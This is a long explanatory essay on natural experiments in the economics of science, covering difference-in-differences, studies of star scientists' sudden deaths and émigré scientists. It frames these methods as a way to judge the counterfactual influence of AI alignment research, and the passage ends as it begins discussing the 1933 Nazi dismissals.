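# Natural experiments in the economics of science and what they can tell us about the influence of AI alignment research

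## What it means to ask whether research would have happened anyway

The economics of science studies how research gets done, who pays for it and how its results spread. Much of its recent work concerns cause and effect. When a prominent biologist dies, a government expels a group of physicists, or a foundation funds one applicant and rejects another with nearly the same score, economists compare what followed with what they think would have followed otherwise. That alternative is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if a given person, group, grant or resource had been absent. Economists call events like these, which nobody arranged for a study, natural experiments. The approach is now mainstream. David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens won the 2021 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for their work on it, as Mölenberg and Vargas Lopes (2022) note in *Natural experiments*.

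The same question arises about AI alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and on detecting when they do not. It includes methods for training a model on people's ratings of its answers, attempts to read a model's internal computations, and tests for deceptive behaviour. The field is young, and a funder deciding whether to support one of its researchers needs to consider whether the work would happen without the grant, as well as whether the resulting papers will be good. If a company would have developed the same training method a few months later because it needed a usable product, the grant only made the method available sooner. If nobody else was looking for the method, it may not have been developed at all without the grant. Historians of the field face the same question about past work, because the usual account credits particular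 results to particular people without establishing what would have happened if those people had not done the research.

### Stating the counterfactual

"Would it have happened anyway?" is too vague to answer, because a researcher can be absent in several ways. A researcher who dies at fifty leaves behind twenty years of papers and former students, while one who never entered the field leaves neither. A researcher who loses a grant keeps working, perhaps on something else, and the money goes to the next applicant, whose output offsets some of the loss. Biographers tend to imagine that the person never entered the field, while funders have to consider what happens when someone loses a grant. Sudden deaths provide evidence about researchers whose careers are cut short.

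Statisticians make the comparison exact with potential outcomes, a framework that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. In the notation of Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, each unit i has two possible outcomes. Let the units be research topics and the outcome be papers per year. Then Yᵢ(1) is what topic i produces if it loses its leading researcher, and Yᵢ(0) is what it produces if it does not. Zᵢ equals 1 for topics that do lose their leader and 0 for the rest. The observable outcome is

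Yᵢ = Zᵢ Yᵢ(1) + (1 − Zᵢ) Yᵢ(0)

The effect on topic i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), but we can observe only one of those two terms. More data on the same topic over the same period cannot reveal the other. Researchers have to estimate it from other topics, or from the same topic at other times, and most of the skill in this literature lies in choosing those comparisons.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to measure. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) gives a checklist for defining it in clinical trials: population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and intercurrent events (things that happen after treatment begins and make the outcome harder to interpret). The checklist carries over to studies of science fairly easily. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The population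 is coauthors on the faculty of American medical schools, and the two treatments are the star's sudden death and the star's survival. The endpoint is a coauthor's papers per year, with more weight on papers in highly cited journals, and the summary measure is an average percentage change. About a tenth of the coauthors had worked with more than one of the dead stars, an intercurrent event that Azoulay and colleagues handled by counting only the first death.

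### Why the obvious comparisons mislead

Comparing scientists who have a grant, a prize or a famous collaborator with scientists who do not doesn't show what the first group would have done anyway, because nobody hands these things out at random. The average gap between funded and unfunded scientists is the sum of the money's effect on those who got it and the gap that would have existed without any money. Suppose that funded applicants write nine papers each and rejected applicants write five. If the funded applicants would have written eight anyway, the grant produced one paper each, and treating the whole gap of four as its effect would wrongly include three papers that are due to selection.

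Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, found evidence of this in data on laboratories funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Across labs, the number of papers a lab published correlated strongly with the money it received in later years, and only weakly with the money it had already received. Later grants cannot have caused earlier papers, so the money was following productive labs. When they compared each lab only with itself in other years, most of the correlation with later funding disappeared, and an extra $100,000 was associated with roughly 0.8 more publications. That figure may still be too high, because the comparison removes only the differences between labs that stay fixed over time. Sattari and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the agency directs money to labs it can tell are about to become more productive.

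*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that, among medical researchers in Russia, publications and citations grew no faster for grant winners than for rejected applicants. Pooling the Russian figures with similar comparisons from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small apparent benefit, but it reflected how already prolific young scientists mature, not the grants.

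Comparing researchers by fame is worse, because they become famous through the same output that the study is meant to explain. Differences between a prizewinner and an obscure colleague mostly reflect why one of them won. *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* proposes comparing winners with nominees who missed out, who at least have similar standing. Comparing scientists by whether they work with a star has the same problem. Scientists choose their coauthors carefully, so those who work with a star probably differed from those who don't before the first joint paper.

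### What a natural experiment adds

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes some units and not others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, a scientist's fatal heart attack is unrelated to whether their topic was about to decline. Without the deaths, topics that lost a leader this way should therefore have developed much like similar topics that kept theirs.

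Scholars disagree about how close a natural experiment comes to a real one. Some reserve the term for true lotteries run by somebody other than the researcher. Titiunik gives the example of the Texas senate, whose members drew slips of paper from a bowl after the 2002 election to learn whether they would serve two years or four. More often, the assignment is like Copenhagen's in 1996, when four of fifteen city districts received their own local governments because officials thought those four were representative of the city. Nobody drew lots, and nobody knows what chance each district had of being chosen. Many researchers call such an assignment "as if random", a phrase Titiunik thinks is harmful. She defines a natural experiment as one where the researcher doesn't control the assignment, the odds are unknown, and some external factor gives each unit a chance of going either way. By that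 definition, it is a kind of observational study and fundamentally different from a randomised trial.

She seems to be right about deaths. Scientists who die at 57, the average age in the 2010 study, may differ from survivors in health, habits or working conditions, and some of those differences could affect their research. But a death has a date, which gives a clear before and after, and there is a reason to think its timing had nothing to do with the topic's future. Critics can dispute that reason, whereas a bare correlation gives them no such reason to examine.

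The event's date also lets researchers use earlier records to sort people into treated and comparison groups, so the event cannot change who is in each group. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* studies a set of NIH investigations that began in 2018 and concerned scientists with ties to China. Its treated group is 35,140 lead investigators who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and its comparison group is 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries over the same years. If the groups had been based on records from 2019, scientists who stopped working with Chinese coauthors because of the investigations would have been put in the wrong group.

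### A worked example

Suppose a leading researcher dies and their topic goes from 40 papers a year to 30. Over the same period, similar topics whose leaders lived go from 40 papers a year to 44.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic that lost its leader | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Comparison topics (average) | 40 | 44 | +4 |

The affected topic fell from 40 papers a year to 30 after the death, while the comparison topics grew from 40 to 44, perhaps because journals multiplied or budgets rose. The affected topic would presumably have grown with them, so the drop of 10 papers understates the loss. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison topics from the change in the affected topic: (30 − 40) − (44 − 40) = −14, so the death reduced the topic's output by 14 papers a year. As a ratio, the affected topic's output was 30/40 = 0.75 of its earlier level and the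 comparison topics' was 44/40 = 1.10 of theirs. Dividing the two gives 0.75/1.10 = 0.68, a fall of 32 per cent relative to the comparison topics.

Both calculations give a counterfactual of 44 papers, but only because every topic started at 40. If the affected topic had started at 80, adding four papers would give 84, and multiplying by 1.10 would give 88. Real estimates also depend on this choice. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined subfields (narrow sets of papers on closely related questions) after the death of a star scientist. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent in the ratio model and by about 12 per cent with plain counts.

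The step from 44 papers elsewhere to 44 papers here rests on parallel trends, the assumption that treated and comparison units would have changed alike without the event. Following the definition in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), one can write it as

E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | treated] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | comparison]

where E means the average, the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after, and the zero in brackets means "without the event". The two groups need not start at the same level; only the changes have to match. Matching in papers and matching in percentages are different assumptions, though, and when the groups start at different levels and output is growing, at most one of them can be true.

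The estimate also depends on two further conditions. The first is that the event has no effect before it happens. A scientist with a terminal diagnosis can choose successors and hand over projects, which Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin call "intellectual estate planning", so sudden deaths give cleaner evidence than long illnesses. The second is that the event does not affect the comparison units. Suppose that two of the four extra papers in the comparison topics came from people who abandoned the dead leader's topic. Without the death the comparison topics would have reached only 42 papers, so the true loss is 12 papers and the estimate of 14 is too large. Such effects, called spillovers, are common in science. In the 2010 study the coauthors of the elite scientists made up 65 per cent of the labour market, so Azoulay and colleagues had to check that the result held after removing treated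 and comparison scientists with close links to each other.

Given these conditions the proof is short, and *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) goes through it line by line. The proof subtracts from each group's observed change the change that would have happened without the event. Under parallel trends the two subtracted amounts are equal, so the difference between the groups stays the same. The comparison group's remainder is zero because the event did not affect it, and the treated group's remainder is the average effect of the event on that group. In the example, the remainders are −10 − 4 = −14 for the treated group and 4 − 4 = 0 for the comparison group. This result applies to topics that lost their leaders and may not hold for topics that kept them.

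### Looking year by year

Nobody can test parallel trends directly, because the assumption is about what would have happened without the event. An event study gives a partial check by estimating the gap between treated and comparison units separately for each year before and after the event, usually relative to the gap in the last year before it.

If the gaps were 1, −1 and 0 papers in the three years before the death, then −5, −10 and −14 afterwards, the pattern would fit a loss that began with the death and built up. If they were instead 8, 4 and 0 before, then −4, −8 and −12 afterwards, the gap was already falling by four papers a year and the death changed nothing. A plain comparison of averages before and after would show a loss in both cases. The later years also help distinguish disruption, where the gap might close after two years, from a more lasting loss, where it keeps widening.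 In the 2010 study, the decline took three to four years to become statistically distinguishable from zero, and the coauthors' output did not recover.

Similar trends in the treated and comparison groups before the event are weaker evidence than they look when researchers chose the comparison group to match those trends. Azoulay and colleagues chose their comparison coauthors partly so that output would follow the same path up to the death. The 2019 study provides stronger evidence because its matching did not use how many papers each subfield had been publishing, yet the treated and comparison subfields still moved together beforehand. Even then, a second event that affected the treated topics at the same moment would not show up in the data from earlier years.

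There is also a question of what exactly a flat line supports. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) separates a version of parallel trends that applies only after the event from a stronger version that applies in every period. Under the weaker version two topics could drift apart for a decade beforehand without contradicting anything. Researchers who take comfort from a flat line are leaning on the stronger one. For scientific topics that seems reasonable, because whatever was pulling two topics apart before a death would rarely stop on the day of the funeral. (Events that strike different units in different years raise a separate problem of technique, though Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, found that older and newer estimators disagreed on the sign of the effect in only 12 to 15 per cent of comparisons from 116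 economics papers.)

### Effects that people confuse

The 14 lost papers are an effect on a topic, which can differ in sign from the effect on the dead researcher's colleagues or on science as a whole. After the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the stars' subfields and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The subfields as a whole grew by 5.2 per cent, though this estimate is imprecise. They could grow despite the collaborators' decline because collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers before the deaths. A study of collaborators alone would therefore have found a large loss when the subfields as a whole had roughly none. The extra papers by non-collaborators may not have added to total knowledge, because those researchers' overall output did not rise. The papers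 replaced work they would have done elsewhere, which economists call displacement.

A funder's estimate of what its money achieved can depend as much on which papers it counts as on whose. For each additional $100,000 in NIH funding, Sattari and colleagues found about 0.8 more publications by anyone who had worked on the lab's grants, but only about 0.12 more that acknowledged the grant.

A scientist's death can change the direction of research as well as the amount. The 30 papers published each year after the death may be about different things from the 40 published each year before it. In the 2019 study, the outsiders' extra papers kept to the subfield's mainstream questions, but they drew on literature from outside it and mostly did not build on the star's work. A count of papers does not measure these differences. To judge whether the change was an improvement, we would have to value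 the new direction, the old one, and whatever the newcomers gave up in the fields they left. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin call the implications for social welfare ambiguous.

It is also hard at first to tell a delayed result from a lost one. Suppose the topic produces 14 fewer papers a year than its counterfactual for three years, then 14 more a year for the next three. The six-year total is unchanged, but a study that stopped after the third year would report a loss of 42 papers. Annual counts also don't show whether someone else later published a particular finding, perhaps in a journal outside the topic. To determine that, we need evidence about who else was working on the problem and how far they had got.

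In judging a person's influence, the most important distinction is between the effect of losing them now and the effect of losing everything they contributed while active. In the worked example, the 40 papers a year before the death already reflect whatever the leader had done for the topic, including the founding paper, the methods that others took up and the students they trained. Difference-in-differences subtracts that starting level, so it estimates only the effect of going without the leader's later years. That effect could be close to zero even for someone whose contribution was enormous, if they did their great work at thirty and everybody had absorbed it by the time they died.

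Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) wrote in their conclusion that a full accounting of a star scientist's influence would need to include the benefits the field received while the star was alive. They added: "We can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise, that would encapsulate this counterfactual." Borjas and Doran (2012) quote this passage in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* and respond by studying the arrival of scientists instead of their loss. Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades in near isolation and were strong in some fields but almost absent from others. When many of them came west after 1990, some American fields therefore received many new people and theorems while others received few. The fields with little Soviet work show roughly what happens when nobody arrives. Deaths cannot supply that comparison, because a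 star who dies has already shaped the field. Even so, the study measures only how the newcomers affected the mathematicians already there during the years the data cover, which is less than a person's lifetime contribution to a field they helped to found.

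## Sudden deaths of leading scientists

Scientists often leave a research topic for reasons related to the topic itself. Some retire, move into administration or take another job because their questions have stopped yielding results, whereas those who die in a car crash do not choose when to leave. Economists had used deaths to estimate how much chief executives matter to firms, and political leaders to countries, before Azoulay and colleagues applied the method to scientific collaboration.

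A death removes only what the scientist would have done next, such as new ideas, joint projects and advice to colleagues. The star's papers keep appearing for a while because coauthors finish them. In a 2008 draft of *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the stars' output as heads of laboratories was down by only 24 per cent in the calendar year after they died. This may help explain why the coauthors' losses took three to four years to become clear.

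Economists study the deaths of eminent scientists partly because they are easier to study. Obituaries, CVs and prize records show when these scientists died, how, and whether they were still working. A small minority of scientists also receives a large share of citations and funding, so a death among them is more likely to show up in the data. The results don't carry over to the death of an average scientist.

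### What coauthors lost

*Superstar Extinction* starts from 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the relevant American labour market. They qualified through funding, citations, patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or early-career awards for promising researchers. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still publishing or winning grants. Azoulay and colleagues established the cause of each death, mostly from obituaries, and excluded the 136 scientists whose deaths their colleagues could have anticipated, leaving 112.

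Those 112 stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched 96 per cent of these coauthors with scientists at a similar career stage and with similar output, who had collaborated to a similar extent with a star who lived. The average coauthor and star had written fewer than three papers together, and about nine years had passed since the last one.

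After a star's death, coauthors' output fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by 5.3 per cent when Azoulay and colleagues excluded papers written with the star. The range of 5 to 8 per cent in their abstract therefore seems to reflect two definitions of output rather than a margin of error. The lower figure is more informative, because people who lose a coauthor will necessarily write fewer papers with that coauthor. Both figures weight papers by journal, so a paper in a prestigious journal counts heavily even if it is rarely cited. As a check, the researchers assigned invented dates of death to the comparison coauthors' stars, ran the analysis on those coauthors alone, and found a precisely estimated effect of zero.

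Scientists publish less after a leading coauthor dies, even if they last wrote together nine years earlier. One possible explanation is that teams lose a skill they can't replace, in which case the closest and most recent coauthors should lose the most output. They did lose slightly more, but the differences were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coauthors with ten or more joint papers wrote about 6 per cent more with other people afterwards, which suggests they were partly making up for the loss, though the estimate is imprecise.

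Another possibility is that stars provide access to money and introductions. Azoulay and colleagues looked for larger losses among coauthors of stars who sat on NIH review panels, coauthors of stars who connected otherwise distant parts of the collaboration network, and former students. They found no significant difference for any of these groups. They could not test whether stars had influence with journal editors, so that explanation remains possible.

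The losses differed most clearly by how close a coauthor's research topics were to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues measured this as the share of subject keywords on the coauthor's papers that also appeared on the star's, using papers from the five years before the death and excluding any the two had written together. Their coefficients imply that output fell by about 17 per cent for the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap and by 6.5 per cent for the rest. (The text of the paper gives 12.2 per cent for the first group, which appears to be the extra loss, not the total.) The gap between the groups only just reaches conventional statistical significance. Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference, and coauthors who had only ever appeared beside the star in the middle of a long author list had no net loss.

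Coauthors of the most cited stars also lost more of their output, about 11 per cent compared with about 3 per cent for coauthors of the others, though this difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Losses did not differ significantly by the star's research funding. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. They call their case circumstantial, which seems right because a star also makes a topic visible to reviewers and funders. People working on the same topic would be the first to suffer when that visibility goes, even if they had never taken an idea from the star.

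Coauthorship also doesn't capture all the ways scientists help each other. Oettl (2012) built on this design by using the acknowledgements in papers to gauge how helpful eminent immunologists had been to their colleagues. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell studied inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018). Like the 2010 study, both concentrated on collaborators, so none of the three could show what happened to people who worked on the same questions but had never written with the person who died.

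### Why the figure changed between drafts

The estimate of a 5 to 8 per cent fall was the third from Azoulay and colleagues. In a draft from December 2007, they reported a fall of 8 to 18 per cent, and a year later the range was 5 to 10 per cent. The research design kept the same outline throughout, so the drafts give an unusual view of how much the estimate depends on the choice of deaths and comparisons.

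| Version | Deaths studied | Comparison coauthors | Fall without the comparison group | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 137 (57 sudden) | Coauthors of 232 living stars | 7% (sudden: 10%) | 18% |
| December 2008 | 161 (69 sudden) | Coauthors of 161 living stars | 7.4% (sudden: 10.5%) | Slightly smaller |
| July 2009 revision | 112 (all sudden) | One matched person for each coauthor | 8.8% | 8.2% |

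The set of deaths changed because the pool of elite scientists grew from 7,276 to 8,963 and then 10,349, and because the last version kept only sudden deaths. The restriction matters because, in the 2008 draft, Azoulay and colleagues found a fall of 10.5 per cent after sudden deaths but only 4.7 per cent after anticipated ones. When people expect a death, some of the loss may come before it, and the stars whose deaths were anticipated published significantly more in the year before they died.

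Yet the estimates for sudden deaths without a comparison group changed little, from 10 to 10.5 to 8.8 per cent. The 18 per cent estimate came from adding a comparison group. For the 2007 draft, Azoulay and colleagues built a statistical model of which stars would die and picked the living stars who were most similar to the dead ones according to that model. The coauthors of those living stars formed the comparison group, and adding them more than doubled the overall estimate. In 2008 the team instead matched each dead star to one living star with a similar record. Adding the new comparison group made the estimated fall slightly smaller, and the result for sudden deaths was no longer statistically significant.

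The problem probably arose because stars with similar records can have quite different coauthors. In the 2007 draft, the comparison coauthors were somewhat less likely to have NIH funding than the treated ones and published fewer papers over their careers. For the final version, Azoulay and colleagues matched the coauthors themselves, partly on their output before the star died, and the estimates with and without the comparison group were nearly the same. Several other details changed between drafts, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each choice contributed. Still, readers learn more about a study's result from knowing who the comparison people were than from knowing that it used "137 star deaths."

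Results for particular kinds of coauthor changed more between versions of the paper than the average result did. In the 2007 version, former students of the star did no better or worse than other coauthors. In the 2008 version they lost twice as much, and in the 2009 version slightly less, though that last difference was not significant. The finding about closeness in ideas remained from the 2008 draft to the final version.

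### Defining a subfield by its words

To include people who never wrote with the star, Azoulay and colleagues had to define the star's topic without relying on coauthorship in their 2019 study. They rejected the usual methods, which group papers that cite each other or share authors, because citation and collaboration could change after the death. If newcomers took up the star's questions without citing the star, a boundary drawn from citations might leave their papers out, and the researchers would then mistake a change in who works on the topic for a decline in the topic.

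Azoulay and colleagues defined subfields by the similarity of papers' text. They used PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, which finds related articles by comparing the words in titles and abstracts and, above all, the subject headings that professional indexers give each paper. They started from every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death, because in the life sciences the last name usually belongs to the head of the laboratory. Each of these source papers and its related articles formed one subfield. They then counted the related papers published each year from 1975 to 2006, excluding the star's own.

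One example is Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In 1998 his laboratory published a paper in *Science* on how genes switch on and off when budding yeast forms spores. PubMed returned 72 related research articles for it, some older and some newer. One, about a protein that controls genes during the same process, had a similarity score of 94 per cent, and the least similar scored 62 per cent. Herskowitz was last author on 12 papers between 1998 and 2002, so he is associated with 12 subfields.

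These subfields are very small, each covering roughly a single research problem. By the year of the star's death, the average subfield contained 76 papers, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no papers in common. A yeast geneticist who had spent years on a neighbouring problem could therefore count as an outsider to Herskowitz's work on spores, so the arrival of outsiders is less dramatic than it sounds.

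Authors write their own titles and abstracts, and some may borrow fashionable terms to place their work in a popular area. Azoulay and colleagues accept that social influence can therefore affect the subfield boundaries. Since the same algorithm defines the comparison subfields, this would bias the result only if authors changed their wording more after a scientist's death than authors in the comparison subfields did.

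The sample of deaths was broader than in 2010. Out of 12,935 stars, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and there was no age limit. Only 185, or 41 per cent, died suddenly. Another 229 died after a long illness, as Herskowitz did, and in 37 cases the cause was unclear. Including anticipated deaths is an obvious weakness, given the trouble they had caused in the earlier drafts. Azoulay and colleagues kept them to have enough deaths for finer comparisons. When they analysed sudden and anticipated deaths separately, outsiders' papers rose slowly after both, and the main results held in each group, though with less precision. The estimates for the years before the death varied more in the anticipated group but showed no clear trend.

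### Choosing the comparison subfields

For each source paper, Azoulay and colleagues searched the same journal and year for papers whose last author was a star who did not die. They kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose star was within five years of the deceased star's age. This gave ten comparisons for the Herskowitz paper, all from *Science* in 1998. One was a study of how the hepatitis C virus behaves in the body, led by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. By the end of 2003, the hepatitis paper had 514 citations and Herskowitz's yeast paper had 344, which put both in the top 1 per cent for their age.

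Yeast spores and hepatitis C have little in common scientifically, but the match is based on the idea that topics tend to grow and fade in similar ways when their papers are equally prominent and were published in the same place at the same time by scientists of similar age and standing. A closer topic would have created a different problem, because researchers could move between it and the star's topic after the death. Azoulay and colleagues removed any comparison whose source paper was related to the treated one.

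The procedure produced 3,076 treated subfields and 31,142 comparison subfields. Each comparison subfield was assigned the date of death from its matched treated subfield, so that both could be compared before and after that date. At that date, the treated subfields contained 76 papers on average and the comparison subfields 77, although the matching did not use the number of papers.

The estimating equation is an extended form of difference-in-differences. If yᵢₜ is the number of papers in subfield i in year t, then its expected value is

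E[yᵢₜ] = exp(β₀ + β₁Afterᵢₜ + β₂Afterᵢₜ × Treatedᵢ + f(Ageᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ)

Afterᵢₜ switches from 0 to 1 in the year after the death, and Treatedᵢ is 1 for subfields whose star died. γᵢ is a constant for each subfield that accounts for its permanent features, such as a need for costly equipment. δₜ is a constant for each calendar year that accounts for changes common to all subfields, such as the general growth in journals and papers. f(Ageᵢₜ) accounts for how subfields typically develop as they age, counting from the year of the source paper.

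Those last terms matter because activity in both groups rose to a peak about two years before the death and then declined. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall even in topics whose star survived. β₁ captures any change around the date that both groups share and the other terms miss, so β₂ measures the effect of the death. Azoulay and colleagues took this precaution from Jaravel, Petkova and Bell.

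Because the terms are inside an exponential, they multiply the number of papers instead of adding to it. In the earlier worked example, the affected topic published 30 papers a year instead of an expected 44, which corresponds to a β₂ of −0.38, the natural logarithm of 30/44. For papers by people who had never written with the star, the estimate of β₂ was 0.082, and exp(0.082) is 1.086, which gives the 8.6 per cent rise. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of papers would not work, since 31 per cent of the yearly counts are zero and zero has no logarithm. In calculating the margin of error, Azoulay and colleagues grouped all subfields of the same star together, because the 12 subfields that lost Herskowitz were all affected by the same death.

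### Collaborators retreat and outsiders arrive

The table below gives the main estimates with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the reported standard errors, and adds the results for NIH grants.

| Work by | Change in papers | 95% interval | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators | −20.7% | −29% to −11% | −23% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +3% to +15% | +12% |
| Everyone | +5.2% | −1% to +11% | +5% |

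The 20.7 per cent fall in collaborators' output includes only papers in the star's subfields, whereas the much smaller fall of 5 to 8 per cent in *Superstar Extinction* includes everything a coauthor published, weighted by journal. If both figures are roughly right, many collaborators moved to other questions rather than stopping work.

The collaborators' decline offsets less than a third of the outsiders' extra output when both are measured as shares of the subfield's total output, although Azoulay and colleagues write that it largely offsets it. The percentages in the table make the offset look larger because they have different bases. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so their decline reduces the subfield's output by 2.3 per cent, while the rise among everyone else adds about 7.7 per cent. The net gain of 5.4 per cent is close to the direct estimate of 5.2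 per cent. The interval around the direct estimate includes zero, so a reader can be fairly confident that the authorship of these subfields changed, but much less confident that the subfields grew.

The effects grew year by year and did not fade, which suggests that they were not just the result of a brief flurry of memorial issues and tributes. The division between collaborators and outsiders is imperfect, because collaborators can be identified in the data only if they were American medical faculty or had NIH grants. Later papers by a foreign coauthor of the star could therefore be counted as outsiders' work. Such papers probably declined after the death, as other collaborators' papers did, so this error would make the outsiders' gain look smaller than it was.

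The gain was concentrated among papers that other scientists later cited heavily. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper against all biomedical papers from the same year, so that changes within one subfield could not shift the ranking. The comparison covered about 17 million articles across all years.

| Rank by long-run citations | Change in outsiders' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
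| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last is clearly positive but imprecisely estimated, with an interval from about 17 to 61 per cent, and its category contains few papers by definition. The pattern rules out one dismissive explanation, that second-rate researchers moved in for easy publications.

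Text similarity and citations suggest that the newcomers brought outside ideas to mainstream questions. Most of the growth came in papers similar in text to the star's source paper. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by 14 per cent, while those that cited at least one paper from it did not increase. Papers that never cited the star rose by 16 per cent and those that did by 8 per cent. The new papers also tended to cite more recent work. A separate measure, based on whether later papers continue to cite a paper's predecessors, gave no sign that the newcomers had overturned the subfield's established ideas.

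### Why outsiders waited

The growth in a dead star's subfield came mainly from people who had done little or no work there before, rather than from the star's rivals, who were the obvious candidates to take over. Azoulay and colleagues found this by calculating how much of each author's earlier work had been in the subfield. Most of the newcomers had already published on other topics.

Outsiders may enter a field only after a star dies because the star had kept them out, which he or she could have done by turning down their grant applications or papers. But only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Excluding them hardly changed the results. Stars can also review papers anonymously or speak against someone in private, which these data don't record.

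Azoulay and colleagues prefer the explanation that outsiders were reluctant to compete with somebody so prominent. If so, the deaths of more eminent stars should bring in more outsiders. They split the subfields at the median of four measures of eminence, and each time the estimated rise in outsiders' papers was larger where the star had been more eminent. With eminence measured by citations, the rise was 13 per cent in the upper half and 4 per cent in the lower. It was 18 and 1 per cent with research funding as the measure, and 13 and 7 per cent with the share of the subfield's papers that the star had written.

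After a star dies, the remaining collaborators may still discourage newcomers. Among the subfields of the more cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 16 per cent where the star's collaborators had written few editorials and by 9 per cent where they had written many. The number of editorials is a rough measure of how many collaborators edited journals. Outsiders' papers rose by 19 per cent where collaborators held a small share of the subfield's NIH funding and by 9 per cent where they held a large one. There was no detectable rise where collaborators had sat on NIH review panels, though few subfields had such collaborators. The gains were also smaller in subfields whose papers closely resembled one another and in those where researchers tended to all write papers together, but these differences were not statistically significant.

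This part of the study is weaker than the main result, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge. Even if it is random which star dies in a given year, it is not random which stars have powerful friends or write in close-knit subfields, so a comparison of the two halves may pick up other differences between them. Eminent stars, for example, tend to work on important problems, which attract newcomers whenever an opening appears. The largest gains also came in subfields where the star's own line of work had been losing momentum before the death. Deterrence is consistent with all of this, but the data do not directly show anyone who wanted to enter the field deciding against it while the star was alive.

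Most of the effect in the 2019 study came from the subfields of stars who died younger. The sample included stars who died as late as 91, and a tenth were over 73, but for older stars the effect was small and imprecise. The 2007 draft of *Superstar Extinction* contains a similar result for coauthors, in which Azoulay and colleagues found no effect when the star died at 75 or older. The title of the 2019 study comes from a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck, who thought that new truths win because their opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that is used to them. That suggests elderly leaders holding on to outdated views, but the scientists whose absence made a difference were still in the middle of their work, which fits competition better as an explanation.

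### Whether the extra papers added knowledge

The newcomers' papers on the star's topic displaced work on other topics, but Azoulay and colleagues showed this only for the number of papers and grants. Whether the quality of the newcomers' work changed remains open. If they would have written equally influential papers on other topics, the 38 per cent rise in top papers on the star's topic was offset by a loss of such papers on the others. If the star's old topic gave them a better use for their ideas, some of the rise is a real gain. Analysing the newcomers' most cited papers across all their topics would help to distinguish these possibilities.

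The comparison covers only the years the star would still have had, so a livelier subfield after the death does not mean that the star had been holding science back for an entire career. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' net contribution was probably positive. They also suggest that a dominant figure could be useful in a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on each other's work. They add that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

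All of this evidence comes from the academic life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent groups on narrow problems. An outsider with a laboratory can move to a new problem without asking permission. In particle physics, access to a few very expensive machines may determine who takes over, and Azoulay and colleagues expect that to favour insiders. They could test this only indirectly, by separating out the tenth of subfields that relied heavily on clinical trials, which need large organisations to run them. The estimates for those subfields were similar in size but too imprecise to settle the matter. They also suggest that fields in which people work alone may be easier for outsiders to take over. They leave open whether the results apply to research inside companies, where market signals help determine which problems people work on.

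## Expulsions and émigrés

Deaths usually remove scientists from a field one at a time, but hundreds can move within a few years when a government expels part of its scientific community or opens a closed border. Most of them keep working elsewhere, so economists can study the places that gained scientists as well as the places that lost them. The best evidence on losses comes from the Nazi dismissals of 1933. To study gains, economists have looked at the German Jewish chemists who came to the United States in the 1930s and the Soviet mathematicians who came after 1990, and the findings seem to conflict.

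### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. A single Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, fought at the front in the First World War, or lost a father or son in it. Many of those exempted left anyway, and the government withdrew the exemption in 1935. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to measure how much a mathematics department's professors matter to its doctoral students.

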